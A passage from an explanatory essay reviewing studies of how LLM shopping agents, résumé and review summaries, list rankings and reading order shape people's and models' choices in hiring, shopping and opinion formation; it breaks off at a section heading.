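None of these remedies helps when a model stops looking before it has seen all the options. Microsoft researchers studied this in a simulated market where LLM agents shop for customers and other agents sell for restaurants and building contractors. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a buying agent searches for businesses, messages some of them, receives offers and pays for one. The customer's benefit is

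$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $P$ is the price, $V$ is what a suitable order is worth to the customer, and $F$ is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that buys the wrong meal therefore loses the whole price.

With 100 customers and 300 restaurants, the researchers varied how many search results each agent received. Increasing the number from three to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they could see, but Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them and did no better as a result.

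In a separate test, when three identical businesses appeared in the search results, the leading models chose among them almost evenly, while the small Qwen3-4B picked the third in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches. But when identical offers arrived one after another, every model favoured the first, accepting it 60–100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists can lead to worse choices because they bring in more unsuitable businesses, some of which reply early, and the agent accepts one of their offers before a better one arrives. They note that the design of the market may also contribute.

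So a model can pass an order-swap test on a list and still depend heavily on what reaches it first. An AI recruiting agent that messages applicants and books the earliest acceptable reply could have the same weakness. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may depend less on what arrives first. When the researchers gave agents the three best-matching businesses directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome. This result fits the wildfire game, where people also did better with fewer options, and it gives some reason to filter the pool before an LLM agent starts work, provided the filter is good.

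### When only the name changes

Many screening tools use an LLM to summarise applicants for a recruiter or another model. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) examined whether an applicant's name affects the summary. They created about 1,000 synthetic résumés, matched them with real job adverts and gave each résumé eight names, a male and a female name for each of four groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian). Four models (GPT-4o-mini and three smaller open models) then produced 982,656 summaries, each with three factual sentences and a fourth explaining how well the applicant suited the job.

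On average, the name had little effect on the summaries. Their length differed by less than one word between groups, and their positive or negative tone was almost identical. The factual sentences stayed faithful to the résumé, with slightly more variation in the third than in the first.

The fourth sentence was different, though only in a minority of cases. The researchers scored how strongly it presented the applicant as someone who takes initiative, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one applicant for a chief executive post, Llama mentioned "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's, which scored 0.08. It mentioned "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" when the name was a Black man's, which scored 0.90. Large gaps like this were more common when the name changed than when the model ran again with the same name, especially in the open models.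 GPT-4o-mini showed little difference.

To test whether such wording matters, Nghiem and colleagues had two LLMs act as hiring judges and rate each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. When the judges were given the résumés themselves, they consistently scored some groups higher than others. This pattern largely disappeared when they were given only the fourth sentence of each summary, presumably because the summaries almost never contained the applicant's name. But individual applicants' scores became less stable. The share of applicants whose score varied by two points or more across the eight names rose from 5.4% to 14.0% with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and from 8.1% to 20.6% with Gemma.

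A comparison of group averages would not detect this. Suppose two applicants each apply under name A and name B, and the pass mark is 6. The first scores 8 as A and 5 as B, and the second scores 5 as A and 8 as B. Both names average 6.5 and both pass half the time, so an auditor who compares the groups finds no problem. Yet each applicant passes under one name and fails under the other. To catch this, the auditor has to compare versions of the same applicant. Nghiem and colleagues count how many of the 28 possible pairs of names lead to different decisions. If $k$ of the eight versions pass, the share is

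$$\frac{k(8-k)}{28}$$

which is zero when all or none pass and 15/28, or 54%, when three do.

Other results from the study make the finding less worrying. LLM judges that read all four sentences were about as stable overall as those that read the résumé, and the extra instability remained mainly where the fourth sentence had varied most. Of the cases in which a new name changed the wording sharply, 72–88% were also unstable when the model ran twice with the same name, so the name mostly affected summaries that were already unstable. This suggests an inexpensive check, in which the model generates each summary twice and a person reviews the applicants whose summaries differ most. No human recruiters took part, so the study can't show whether people would react to the wording as the LLM judges did.

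Newer models seem to treat groups similarly on average. None of the 36 comparisons between racial groups that Vohra and Ravikiran planned in advance remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Roy and colleagues found no average gap in scores between surnames from India's officially disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames, but they did find individual cases where scores differed. For example, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened résumé 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy", after giving the full version 85 under both names. They looked for such cases after the main test, so some may be ordinary variation between runs.

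### Résumés the screening model could have written

Applicants now use LLMs too. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several LLMs rewrite only the opening summaries of 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Each model then chose between its own version and the human one. After the researchers adjusted for measurable differences in the writing, the larger models had a self-preference of 67–82%. This figure is the chance that a model picked its own version minus the chance that it picked the human one, so 82% means that it picked its own about 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

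The researchers then simulated a shortlist by having the model choose four of ten applications. Five had human-written summaries, and the other five had the model's own rewrites of those summaries. Depending on the occupation, applicants with the model's text were 23–60% more likely to be chosen. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

The models' preference for their own summaries was weaker, and sometimes reversed, when the alternative was written by another LLM. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. The choice was also artificial, because the models saw only two summaries, without the work history a real screener would have. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested how much that history matters. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and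 nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the screeners saw only the letter, the most favoured model's letters scored 0.45 points above the average. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points.

That effect is small on a ten-point scale, but small differences matter near a cut-off. Pagan and colleagues also gave the stronger candidates letters written by one model and the weaker candidates letters written by another. With the worst pair of models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones solely because of which model wrote their letters. Every screener tended to mark down letters by the two models in the study that people can run free on a laptop, so applicants who don't pay for a better tool may be at a disadvantage.

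To explain the preference, Xu and colleagues point to evidence that LLMs can recognise their own text. Pagan and colleagues attribute most of the preference to ordinary features of style, such as readability and how closely a letter echoes the advert. Many screeners reward these features regardless of who wrote the letter. An application's content can also affect its rating. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) compared résumés of the same candidate that differed in attitude to AI, and most models marked down the version that expressed professional scepticism about AI.

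The remedy depends on which explanation is right. When Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, Llama 3.3's self-preference fell from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's fell only from 82% to 61%. Adding two small models with little self-preference and taking a majority vote reduced the rates to 23% and 30%, respectively. If shared taste in style is the main cause, a panel of large models that like the same style would help less. Choosing a neutral screener is also difficult. Of the nine models Pagan and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most sensitive to who had written the letter when it saw only the letter, and the least sensitive when it also saw the CV.

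## How position in a list and reading order change choices

Suppose the software gives the manager a list of 100 names, with the best match at the top. She may never open the files near the bottom. If she reads them all, the early ones may affect how she judges the rest. Experiments with shoppers, voters and radiologists have tested both possibilities, and the evidence that people skip the lower items is much stronger.

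### Being seen and being chosen

Researchers who study search engines often use the examination model, which splits a click into two steps:

$$P(\text{click at rank } k) = P(\text{looked at rank } k) \times P(\text{chosen if looked at})$$

An item's position in the list affects only whether the manager looks at it, and its quality affects only whether she picks it after looking. The formula has the same form as the one for a filter, except that the filtering depends on what the manager looks at.

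Suppose Asha and Ben are equally good applicants, and a manager has a 20% chance of inviting either one once she has read the file. She opens the third file on her list 90% of the time and the thirtieth 30% of the time. If Asha is third and Ben thirtieth, she has an 18% chance of an invitation and he has a 6% chance, so Asha gets three-quarters of the invitations that go to the pair. If they swap places, Ben gets three-quarters, even though the manager's opinion of them is the same.

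In this model, a low place also hurts a strong candidate more than a weak candidate. If the manager would invite someone 60% of the time, moving that person from third to thirtieth cuts the chance of an invitation from 54% to 18%, a loss of 36 points. Someone she would invite 10% of the time loses only 6 points. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue*, which combined about a million sessions on the travel site Travelocity with randomised experiments, reported a similar pattern for hotels, with a low place hurting higher-class hotels more.

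Ordinary click records are a poor guide to how much a result's position matters. A 2015 paper by the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate, cites an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine. The top result drew 32.5% of the clicks and the second drew 17.6%. But a search engine tries to put the best result first, so the top result would have drawn more clicks even if people had read the page in a random order. To separate the effect of position from that of quality, researchers have to reorder the results for reasons unrelated to quality.

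*It's the Algorithm*, a field experiment run with the search engine DuckDuckGo, tested how position affects choices in searches about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It covered more than 463,000 results pages that contained links to Russian state-affiliated outlets with a record of publishing false information. On randomly chosen pages, the researchers moved those links down by about eight places, and the rate at which people chose them fell from 5.84% to 2.90%. People were not significantly more likely to leave without clicking anything, so most who would have chosen those links presumably took another result.

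The same data show that clicks on ordinary rankings can exaggerate the effect of position. Across all the pages, each place further down was associated with 22% lower odds of a click, and with 26% lower odds for the state-affiliated links. If position alone caused that 26% drop, moving a link down eight places would cut its odds by about 91%, but the random demotion cut them by about half. Relevance probably explains part of the gap, because the search engine had already put the links that best matched the search near the top.

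### Hotels in random order

The travel site Expedia has shown some of its customers hotels in random order. This generally leads to fewer bookings, but it lets the company train its ranking algorithm on choices that the existing ranking has not distorted. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used records of these searches and found that hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings, even though their positions were random. Once customers had clicked on a hotel, though, its position did not affect whether they booked it.

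So rank changed what people looked at but not how they judged it, as the examination model assumes. Using a model of how people search, Ursu estimated an average position effect of $1.92. Earlier estimates from data without random rankings were higher, probably because they counted some of the effect of hotel quality as an effect of position. The figure depends on the model, and Ursu's thesis (2016) gave $2.64. Ursu also calculated there that a ranking based on what customers value would almost double their welfare while raising the site's revenue, so a list that steers people can also benefit them.

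I would be wary of carrying the hotel result straight over to hiring.

ࠀ

A traveller can take in a hotel's price and photographs in seconds, but a résumé takes minutes to read, and a manager may read her fortieth less carefully than her fourth. If so, a low place in the list reduces both factors in the formula.

### Ranked job candidates

Hiring platforms such as LinkedIn and TaskRabbit rank candidates, and some researchers have proposed "fair ranking" algorithms that move people from underrepresented groups up the list so that more employers see them. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju point out that earlier evaluations of these algorithms relied on click models from web search, which can't show whether employers hire the people they see. They instead ran a user study that simulated hiring on TaskRabbit. Fair ranking generally raised the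 selection rates of underrepresented candidates, but the effect depended heavily on the job and on the candidates' profiles.

The examination model gives one reason why. A higher place makes an employer more likely to read a profile, but doesn't change how likely they are to pick the person after reading it. Suppose an employer who needs furniture moved would pick a man 20% of the time after reading his profile and an equally able woman 5% of the time. Moving her from thirtieth place to third triples her chance of being picked, from 1.5% to 4.5%, which is still below the 6% chance of a man in thirtieth place.

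Showing employers people they would otherwise have missed can increase hiring. *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* describes an experiment in which an online labour market suggested workers for employers to recruit. Employers with technical vacancies who got suggestions filled those vacancies at a 20% higher rate than those who did not, with no evidence that other candidates lost out. The suggestions helped most with vacancies likely to attract few applicants. The experiment varied who was recommended, not their order, so it is more relevant to how attention affects hiring than to how rank does.

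### Search results and opinions

Someone booking a hotel chooses one, while someone searching for information on a political candidate reads several pages and forms a view from them. The boldest claims about the power of rankings have been about this second kind of search. Epstein and Robertson called the influence of slanted results on opinions the search engine manipulation effect.

Three of their five experiments took place in San Diego with 102 people each. Participants read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election, and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine that gave everyone the same 30 real results on five pages. One group saw the results ordered from most favourable to Gillard to most favourable to Abbott, a second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured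 neither. Afterwards they said again whom they would vote for. In two of the experiments the researchers disguised the slant by swapping one result near the top with one near the bottom.

The fourth experiment repeated the heavier disguise online with 2,100 Americans. The fifth tested 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election, with three real candidates and no neutral group.

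| Experiment | People | Published shift | Net gain, as a share of people shown a slanted list |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 102 | 48.4% | 22% |
| San Diego, fourth result swapped | 102 | 63.3% | 28% |
| San Diego, third result swapped | 102 | 36.7% | 16% |
| United States, online | 2,100 | 37.1% | 19% |
| India, during the election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 4% |

The last two columns differ because the published measure uses an unusual base, the number of people who backed the favoured candidate before the search. In the first experiment, 31 of the 68 people who saw a slanted list backed that candidate before the search, and 46 did afterwards. The 15 extra supporters are 48.4% of 31 but 22% of 68. With three candidates the base is only about a third of the group, which inflates the percentage further.

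Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that the measure also adds up the gains of rival candidates, although a real search engine could favour only one of them at a time. She gives a three-candidate example where the result exceeds 100%. By her calculation, the Indian experiment moved between 2% and 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate. The widely quoted 20% figure comes from the same experiment, after Epstein and Robertson excluded 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate.

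The effect is smaller after accounting for her criticism, but it remains. In the American online experiment, 6% of the control group moved towards Gillard even though their list was not slanted. After allowing for that shift, the slanted lists still moved support by 18 to 19 percentage points in either direction. The participants knew almost nothing about Australian politics, and those who said they knew the candidates well shifted about half as much. That fits the small effect in India, where voters knew the candidates, and suggests that a manager with long experience of a job would be harder to sway than a new one.

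Few participants noticed the slant. Nobody did in the third San Diego experiment, and only 0.5% did in India. Noticing it did not appear to protect people. In the American sample, the shift was 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed and 36.3% among the rest, though the first group was so small that the difference could be chance.

Later experiments repeated the result. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018) found a shift of 39.0% in a project with 3,600 people in 39 countries. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of homosexuality instead of elections, and found shifts of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% among people without strong views. The data for the first two topics date from 2016. Both papers have Epstein as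 an author and use the same mock search engine and the same procedure, in which people vote, search and vote again, so they are weaker support than studies by independent teams using other methods would be.

### Does the order itself persuade?

The slanted lists ranked one side's pages higher and filled the first page of six results almost entirely with them. People spent most of their time on that page, so they mainly read one side of the argument.

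Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tried to separate these. In their study, 364 people with mild views on topics such as zoos or bottled water each saw one page of ten results, five for and five against. Only the order differed. In the most slanted version, all five results on one side came before all five on the other. People's attitudes moved by about one point on a seven-point scale, and by a similar amount whatever the order. A Bayesian analysis, which compares the evidence for and against an effect, favoured no effect of order by a factor of about 8.6.

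This suggests that rankings persuade mostly by determining which pages people read. However, Draws and colleagues measured how far each attitude moved, regardless of direction, so they could have missed a modest push towards the favoured side. If half the readers would move one point towards zoos and half one point away, and a slanted order changed the split to 70–30, the average distance moved would still be one point. Participants also had to spend at least two minutes on the page, and they spread their clicks more evenly down the list than is usual on the web, so they were less likely to miss lower-ranked pages.

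Another explanation emphasizes trust. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in Epstein's series, suggests that people learn from thousands of simple factual searches that the top result is the right one, then carry that habit over to questions without a right answer. A manager whose software has ranked easy cases well might similarly come to trust the top of its list. The experiment by Draws and colleagues did not support this explanation, but seeing ten results on an unfamiliar page may not be enough to trigger the habit.

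Participants in these opinion experiments did not use a real search engine. The DuckDuckGo experiment took place in the field, but it measured clicks and not what people believed afterwards. Overall, there is strong evidence that items placed low in a list get fewer readers, but only weak evidence that readers think better of an item because it is placed high.

### When the first item wins and when the last does

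If the manager reads everything, the order in which she reads may still matter. Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, proposed a model in which a person keeps a running opinion and adjusts it with each new piece of evidence:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[s(x_k) - R]$$

Here $S_k$ is the strength of her opinion after the $k$th piece, from 0 to 1, and $s(x_k)$ is how strongly she thinks that piece counts for or against the candidate. $R$ is the reference point she compares it with, which is zero if she treats each piece as favourable or unfavourable. The weight $w_k$ is $\alpha S_{k-1}$ for bad news and $\beta(1 - S_{k-1})$ for good news, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how sensitive she is to each. Bad news therefore lowers her opinion more when she likes a candidate than when she already doubts them.

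Say the manager starts undecided about Asha, at 0.5, and is fully sensitive to both good and bad news. The manager reads an excellent work sample worth +0.6 and then a poor reference worth −0.6. Her opinion rises to 0.8 and then drops to 0.32. If she reads the reference first, her opinion drops to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. The order determines whether Asha ends up above or below 0.5, because the second document changes the manager's opinion more than the first.

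The first document counts for more if her attention flags. If she gives the second document only 30% of the weight, she ends at about 0.66 with the work sample first and about 0.34 with the reference first. The model predicts this effect for long series of evidence, as people tire or become set in their views. It also predicts it for short, simple material when people give a single judgement at the end, because they treat the first piece as a starting point and adjust too little for the rest. If they give a judgement after every piece, the last should count for more. The same should happen with complicated material, since people have to work through it step by step even when they give only one judgement.

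By this account, no single order is safest. The same order could bias two managers in opposite directions on the same applicant if one notes a score after each document and the other reads a short file through before deciding.

### An AI summary before or after the reviews

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reading order using Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews, which millions of shoppers now see. They asked 278 people in the United States to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags. Each person first saw the seller's description. Then half read an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. After each step, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

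The summaries came from Amazon, and the researchers made a positive and a negative version of each by manually reversing its judgements, for example changing "easy to set up" to "hard to set up". Positive reviews had four or five stars and negative reviews had one or two, though participants didn't see the stars. Across the four products, each person saw every combination of positive or negative summary with positive or negative reviews, so the summary and the reviews contradicted each other half the time.

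The AI summary shifted people's attitudes in its own direction by about 0.89 points when they read it before the reviews, and by about 0.39 when they read it after. The pattern was nearly the same for likelihood of buying, with shifts of 0.82 and 0.38. The reviews had about the same effect whether people read them first or second.

Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. The researchers estimate that a negative summary shifted attitudes by roughly 1.5 points when it came first and 0.6 when it came second, compared with 0.3 and 0.2 for a positive one. This may be partly because attitudes had more room to fall than to rise. People who read the summary first had seen only the seller's own description by then, which probably left them with a fairly favorable view.

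Wang and colleagues describe the result as anchoring on whichever source came first, but their data support a narrower claim, because reviews did not lose influence when people read them second. When the two sources disagreed, only 22.5% of attitude ratings stayed the same after people read the reviews, compared with 46.2% after they read the summary. Participants gave a rating after every step, and Hogarth and Einhorn predict that the last item has an advantage in that case. Only the results for the reviews fit that prediction. Trust probably explains the difference better than order does, since several participants wrote that they trusted people more than AI.

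Participants were worse at identifying what had influenced them. They ranked the reviews as the most helpful of the three sources, with an average rank of 1.33, compared with 2.31 for the description and 2.36 for the AI summary. But in about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had influenced them more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5% of cases. Asking users whether an AI summary affected them is therefore an unreliable way to find out.

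The shopping was imaginary and the summaries were more one-sided than real ones. The larger difference from real life is that participants had to read both sources, whereas online shoppers can stop after the summary, as recruiters on micro1 mostly did. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* gives some idea of how much less people read when they see a summary first. In its mock search engine, people who saw an answer box above the results clicked on 3.35 results on average, compared with 4.25 without the box. The box did not significantly increase the shift in their votes. Still, if reviews correct misleading summaries, a misleading summary that comes first can both misinform shoppers and discourage them from reading the reviews.

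### Judging before seeing the AI's view

An obvious remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Medicine is a natural place to try this, because a wrong suggestion can do serious harm and doctors can judge unaided. The MASAI trial included a partial version, in which radiologists in the AI group first looked at the images without the AI's marks. Because they all followed this rule, the trial can't show whether it helped.

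*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's view together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's view and could change their answers. The AI gave a confidence level for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above with a red triangle. The researchers counted as correct the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had examined the same images earlier.

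Judging first did reduce the influence of the AI's flags. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its view from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. The 60% confidence threshold gives a sharper test, because findings just below and just above it should be nearly alike apart from the triangle. Among radiologists who saw the AI's view from the start, the share who reported a finding rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it, compared with a rise from 25% to 40% among those who judged first.

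The radiologists who judged first then made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and revised 5% of those that differed from the AI's. The AI alone was 94% accurate. These radiologists were 90% accurate and those who saw the AI's view at once were 91% accurate, a difference too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The radiologists who judged first seem to have anchored on their own answers rather than on the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues point to known reasons why people dislike reversing a decision, such as the effort already spent on it and the tendency to look for evidence that confirms it.

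Whether judging before seeing the AI's view improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. For the findings on which experts agree most, radiologists who saw the AI's view from the start were 96% accurate when it was right and 62% accurate when it was wrong. Those who judged first were 94% and 66% accurate. Judging first therefore lowered accuracy by two points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong, so the two orders would be equally accurate overall if the AI were right two-thirds of the time. If the AI is right more often than that, judging first lowers overall accuracy. These are rough figures from 19 people, and the comparison counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, but it shows why judging first suits a weak or untested system better than a good one.

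Fogliato and colleagues review earlier experiments with lay people, which had similarly mixed results. Green and Chen found marginal gains from having people judge before seeing the AI's advice, Fogliato and others found no difference in an earlier study, and Buçinca and others found that people who judged first relied less on wrong advice. Other ways of forcing people to think, such as showing the AI's advice only on request or making them wait for it, improved decisions but took longer.

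Radiologists who judged each image before seeing the AI's view took about as long as those who saw it immediately. Their median time per image was 139 seconds, compared with 152, and their mean was 191 seconds, compared with 189. Individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate slowdown. Judging first would slow a hiring manager more, because radiologists have to examine every X-ray anyway. A manager who must form her own view of 100 applicants before seeing any scores loses much of the time the software was supposed to save.

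Judging first had other drawbacks. The radiologists who did so found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The flags also had less influence on findings that needed immediate care, where a mistake would matter most. The two groups agreed with those flags almost equally often (67% and 65%), but their rates differed for less urgent findings (76% and 65%).

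## How summaries change choices by rewording the evidence

A manager may read her whole list of applicants in a sensible order but know each one only through two AI-written sentences. The wording of those sentences can sway her even if both are true.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration that rewording changes choices in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72%. Another group of 155 chose between the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a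 one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

Every option leaves 200 survivors on average. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each extra life gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. As a rough illustration, we can give saving $x$ lives a value of $\sqrt{x}$ and losing $x$ lives a value of $-\sqrt{x}$. The word "saved" makes 600 deaths the starting point, so the certain option has a value of $\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1$ and the gamble $\tfrac{1}{3}\sqrt{600} \approx 8.2$, and people choose the certain option. The word "die" makes zero deaths the starting point, so the certain option has a value of $-\sqrt{400} = -20$ and the gamble $-\tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{600} \approx -16.3$, and people gamble.

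A summary can shift the starting point in the same way. But Tversky and Kahneman kept the facts constant, while a summary has to leave out most of its source. Most studies of AI summaries therefore measure the combined effect of framing and lost information.

### What a summary loses or alters

Suppose a former employer writes three paragraphs about Asha. The first praises her technical work, the second mentions two late projects during a staff shortage, and the third contains an offer to rehire her. An AI system condenses this to "Highly skilled engineer with some reliability concerns". The summary omits the staff shortage and the offer to rehire. It changes the tone by presenting two late projects as a trait. It also gives nearly half its words to the first paragraph and none to the last.

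Omissions are the hardest of these to catch. A checker can compare an invented claim with the source, but a missing fact leaves nothing in the summary to check (*COVERAGE-TRACE*, 2026). The manager might look up the "reliability concerns" in the letter, but nothing in the summary would prompt her to look for an offer to rehire.

The emphasis on early text is a form of position bias in the model. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites a study in which models summarising tweets could favour whichever dialect group came first. If Asha's file contains five references, the order in which the software loads them could affect whose view the manager reads.

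### Counting changes of tone and emphasis

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such changes happen. They had LLMs summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN.

To measure tone, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and counted the summaries whose label differed from the source's. To measure early-text emphasis, they split each source into three equal parts and calculated how similar in meaning the summary was to each part. A summary counted as favouring the start if

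$$s_{\text{beginning}} > s_{\text{middle}} + 0.05$$

where $s$ is a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. A summary that scores 0.90 against the beginning and 0.83 against the middle counts, and one that scores 0.86 and 0.83 doesn't.

In an earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), summaries from four models changed the tone of the source text in an average of 21.86% of cases and favoured its beginning in 5.94%. The published version added two newer models, and the averages rose to 26.42% and 10.12%.

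| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Favoured the start, reviews | Favoured the start, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 4B (added later) | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B (added later) | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

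The two added models account for the whole increase. They changed the tone in about 36% of cases and favoured the start of the text in about 18%. Newer models were therefore not safer in this test, though all six are now old and most are small.

The tone measure is also noisy. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched customers' star ratings for 92% of a sample of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and, independently, 8% of summaries, the two labels would disagree about 15% of the time even if no summary changed the tone. That is close to the rates of tone change measured on reviews for GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models (14.5–16.0%). The errors are probably not independent, since a review that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is hard to label, so some of those changes must be real. But the lower figures in the table are weak evidence of distortion compared with the higher ones.

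In the published peer reviews, one reviewer also pointed out that the study had no human summaries for comparison, and that choosing what to emphasise is part of summarising. Alessa and colleagues answered that every part of an interview is equally valid. The handling editor disagreed, saying that if that were true, there would be no point in summarising.

*Left, Right, or Center* (2026) found that news headlines and summaries by models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to pull the political slant towards the centre. Counting positive and negative labels could miss this shift. Only Gemini 3 Pro judged the slant, so the measured size of the shift depends on what that model rates as centrist.

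*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested whether leaving out important details leads to worse decisions. The chatbots it studied dropped such details after storing a user's preference for short answers. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, played a non-expert who read the answer and made a plan. The plans were harmful or uninformed in 20% of cases in the baseline condition and 20–23% in the others. The omissions mattered little because the reader filled the gaps from its own knowledge and was less confident after very short answers. With Asha's letter, a hiring manager couldn't fill the gaps this way, because general knowledge wouldn't tell her about the offer to rehire.

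### From altered reviews to purchases

The same peer reviewer complained that Alessa and colleagues had assumed, without testing it, that altered text changes what people decide. They responded with an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or LLM summaries of those reviews. They chose summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

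UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users* reports that participants would have bought the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original review. The published abstract describes people as 32% more likely to buy after reading the summary, but the 32 is a gap in percentage points. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives the unrounded rates as 83.7% and 52.3%, a gap of 31.4 points, or 60% in relative terms. People were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product.

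Because of how the researchers chose the summaries, these figures don't describe the average AI summary. In the earlier version of the study, only about 4% of each model's summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. Summaries more often turned a positive review neutral, in 6–7% of cases for three of the models and 21% for Phi-3-mini. If 4% of summaries raised purchases by 31 points and the rest had no effect, the average increase would be a little over one point, and the summaries that made positive reviews neutral would probably reduce it further. The experiment shows that a badly reframed summary can change a choice, but nobody read an accurate summary, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the tone and how much from the shorter format.

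### A summary on the search page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, better separated the effect of a summary from the effect of the evidence. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, with four emphasising benefits, four emphasising harms and four neutral. Some people saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summary used only information from the results, so it gave readers no new facts.

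It still moved their opinions. On a six-point scale, attitudes were 0.38 points more favourable after a summary of the benefits and 0.40 points less favourable after a summary of the harms than in the group that saw no summary. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small. Summaries of harms also shifted people's intentions (for example, to drink raw milk) by 0.35 points and their support for restrictions by 0.34. The shifts from summaries of benefits were 0.15 and 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. A direct comparison of the two kinds of summary found no reliable difference, although the pattern resembles the Amazon experiment, where negative summaries had a stronger effect.

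A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, mainly when it covered harms, but its position had no reliable effect on intentions or policy views. Position also made no detectable difference to how useful people found the summary, how much they trusted it or whether they would switch the feature off. User ratings would therefore not have revealed the effect of position on attitudes.

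Summaries of benefits changed attitudes only among people whose general trust in AI was above about 3.4 on a six-point scale. Summaries of harms changed attitudes regardless of trust, but affected intentions and policy views only among people with more trust. Participants rated their trust after seeing the page, so the summary may have influenced their ratings. Summaries of benefits also had more effect on people who knew little about the topic, much as slanted rankings did on people who knew little about the candidates.

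Participants couldn't click on the results and hadn't chosen the question. The summaries were also deliberately one-sided. A real search summary would usually mention both sides, so its effect on opinion should normally be smaller.

### Summaries of hotels and products

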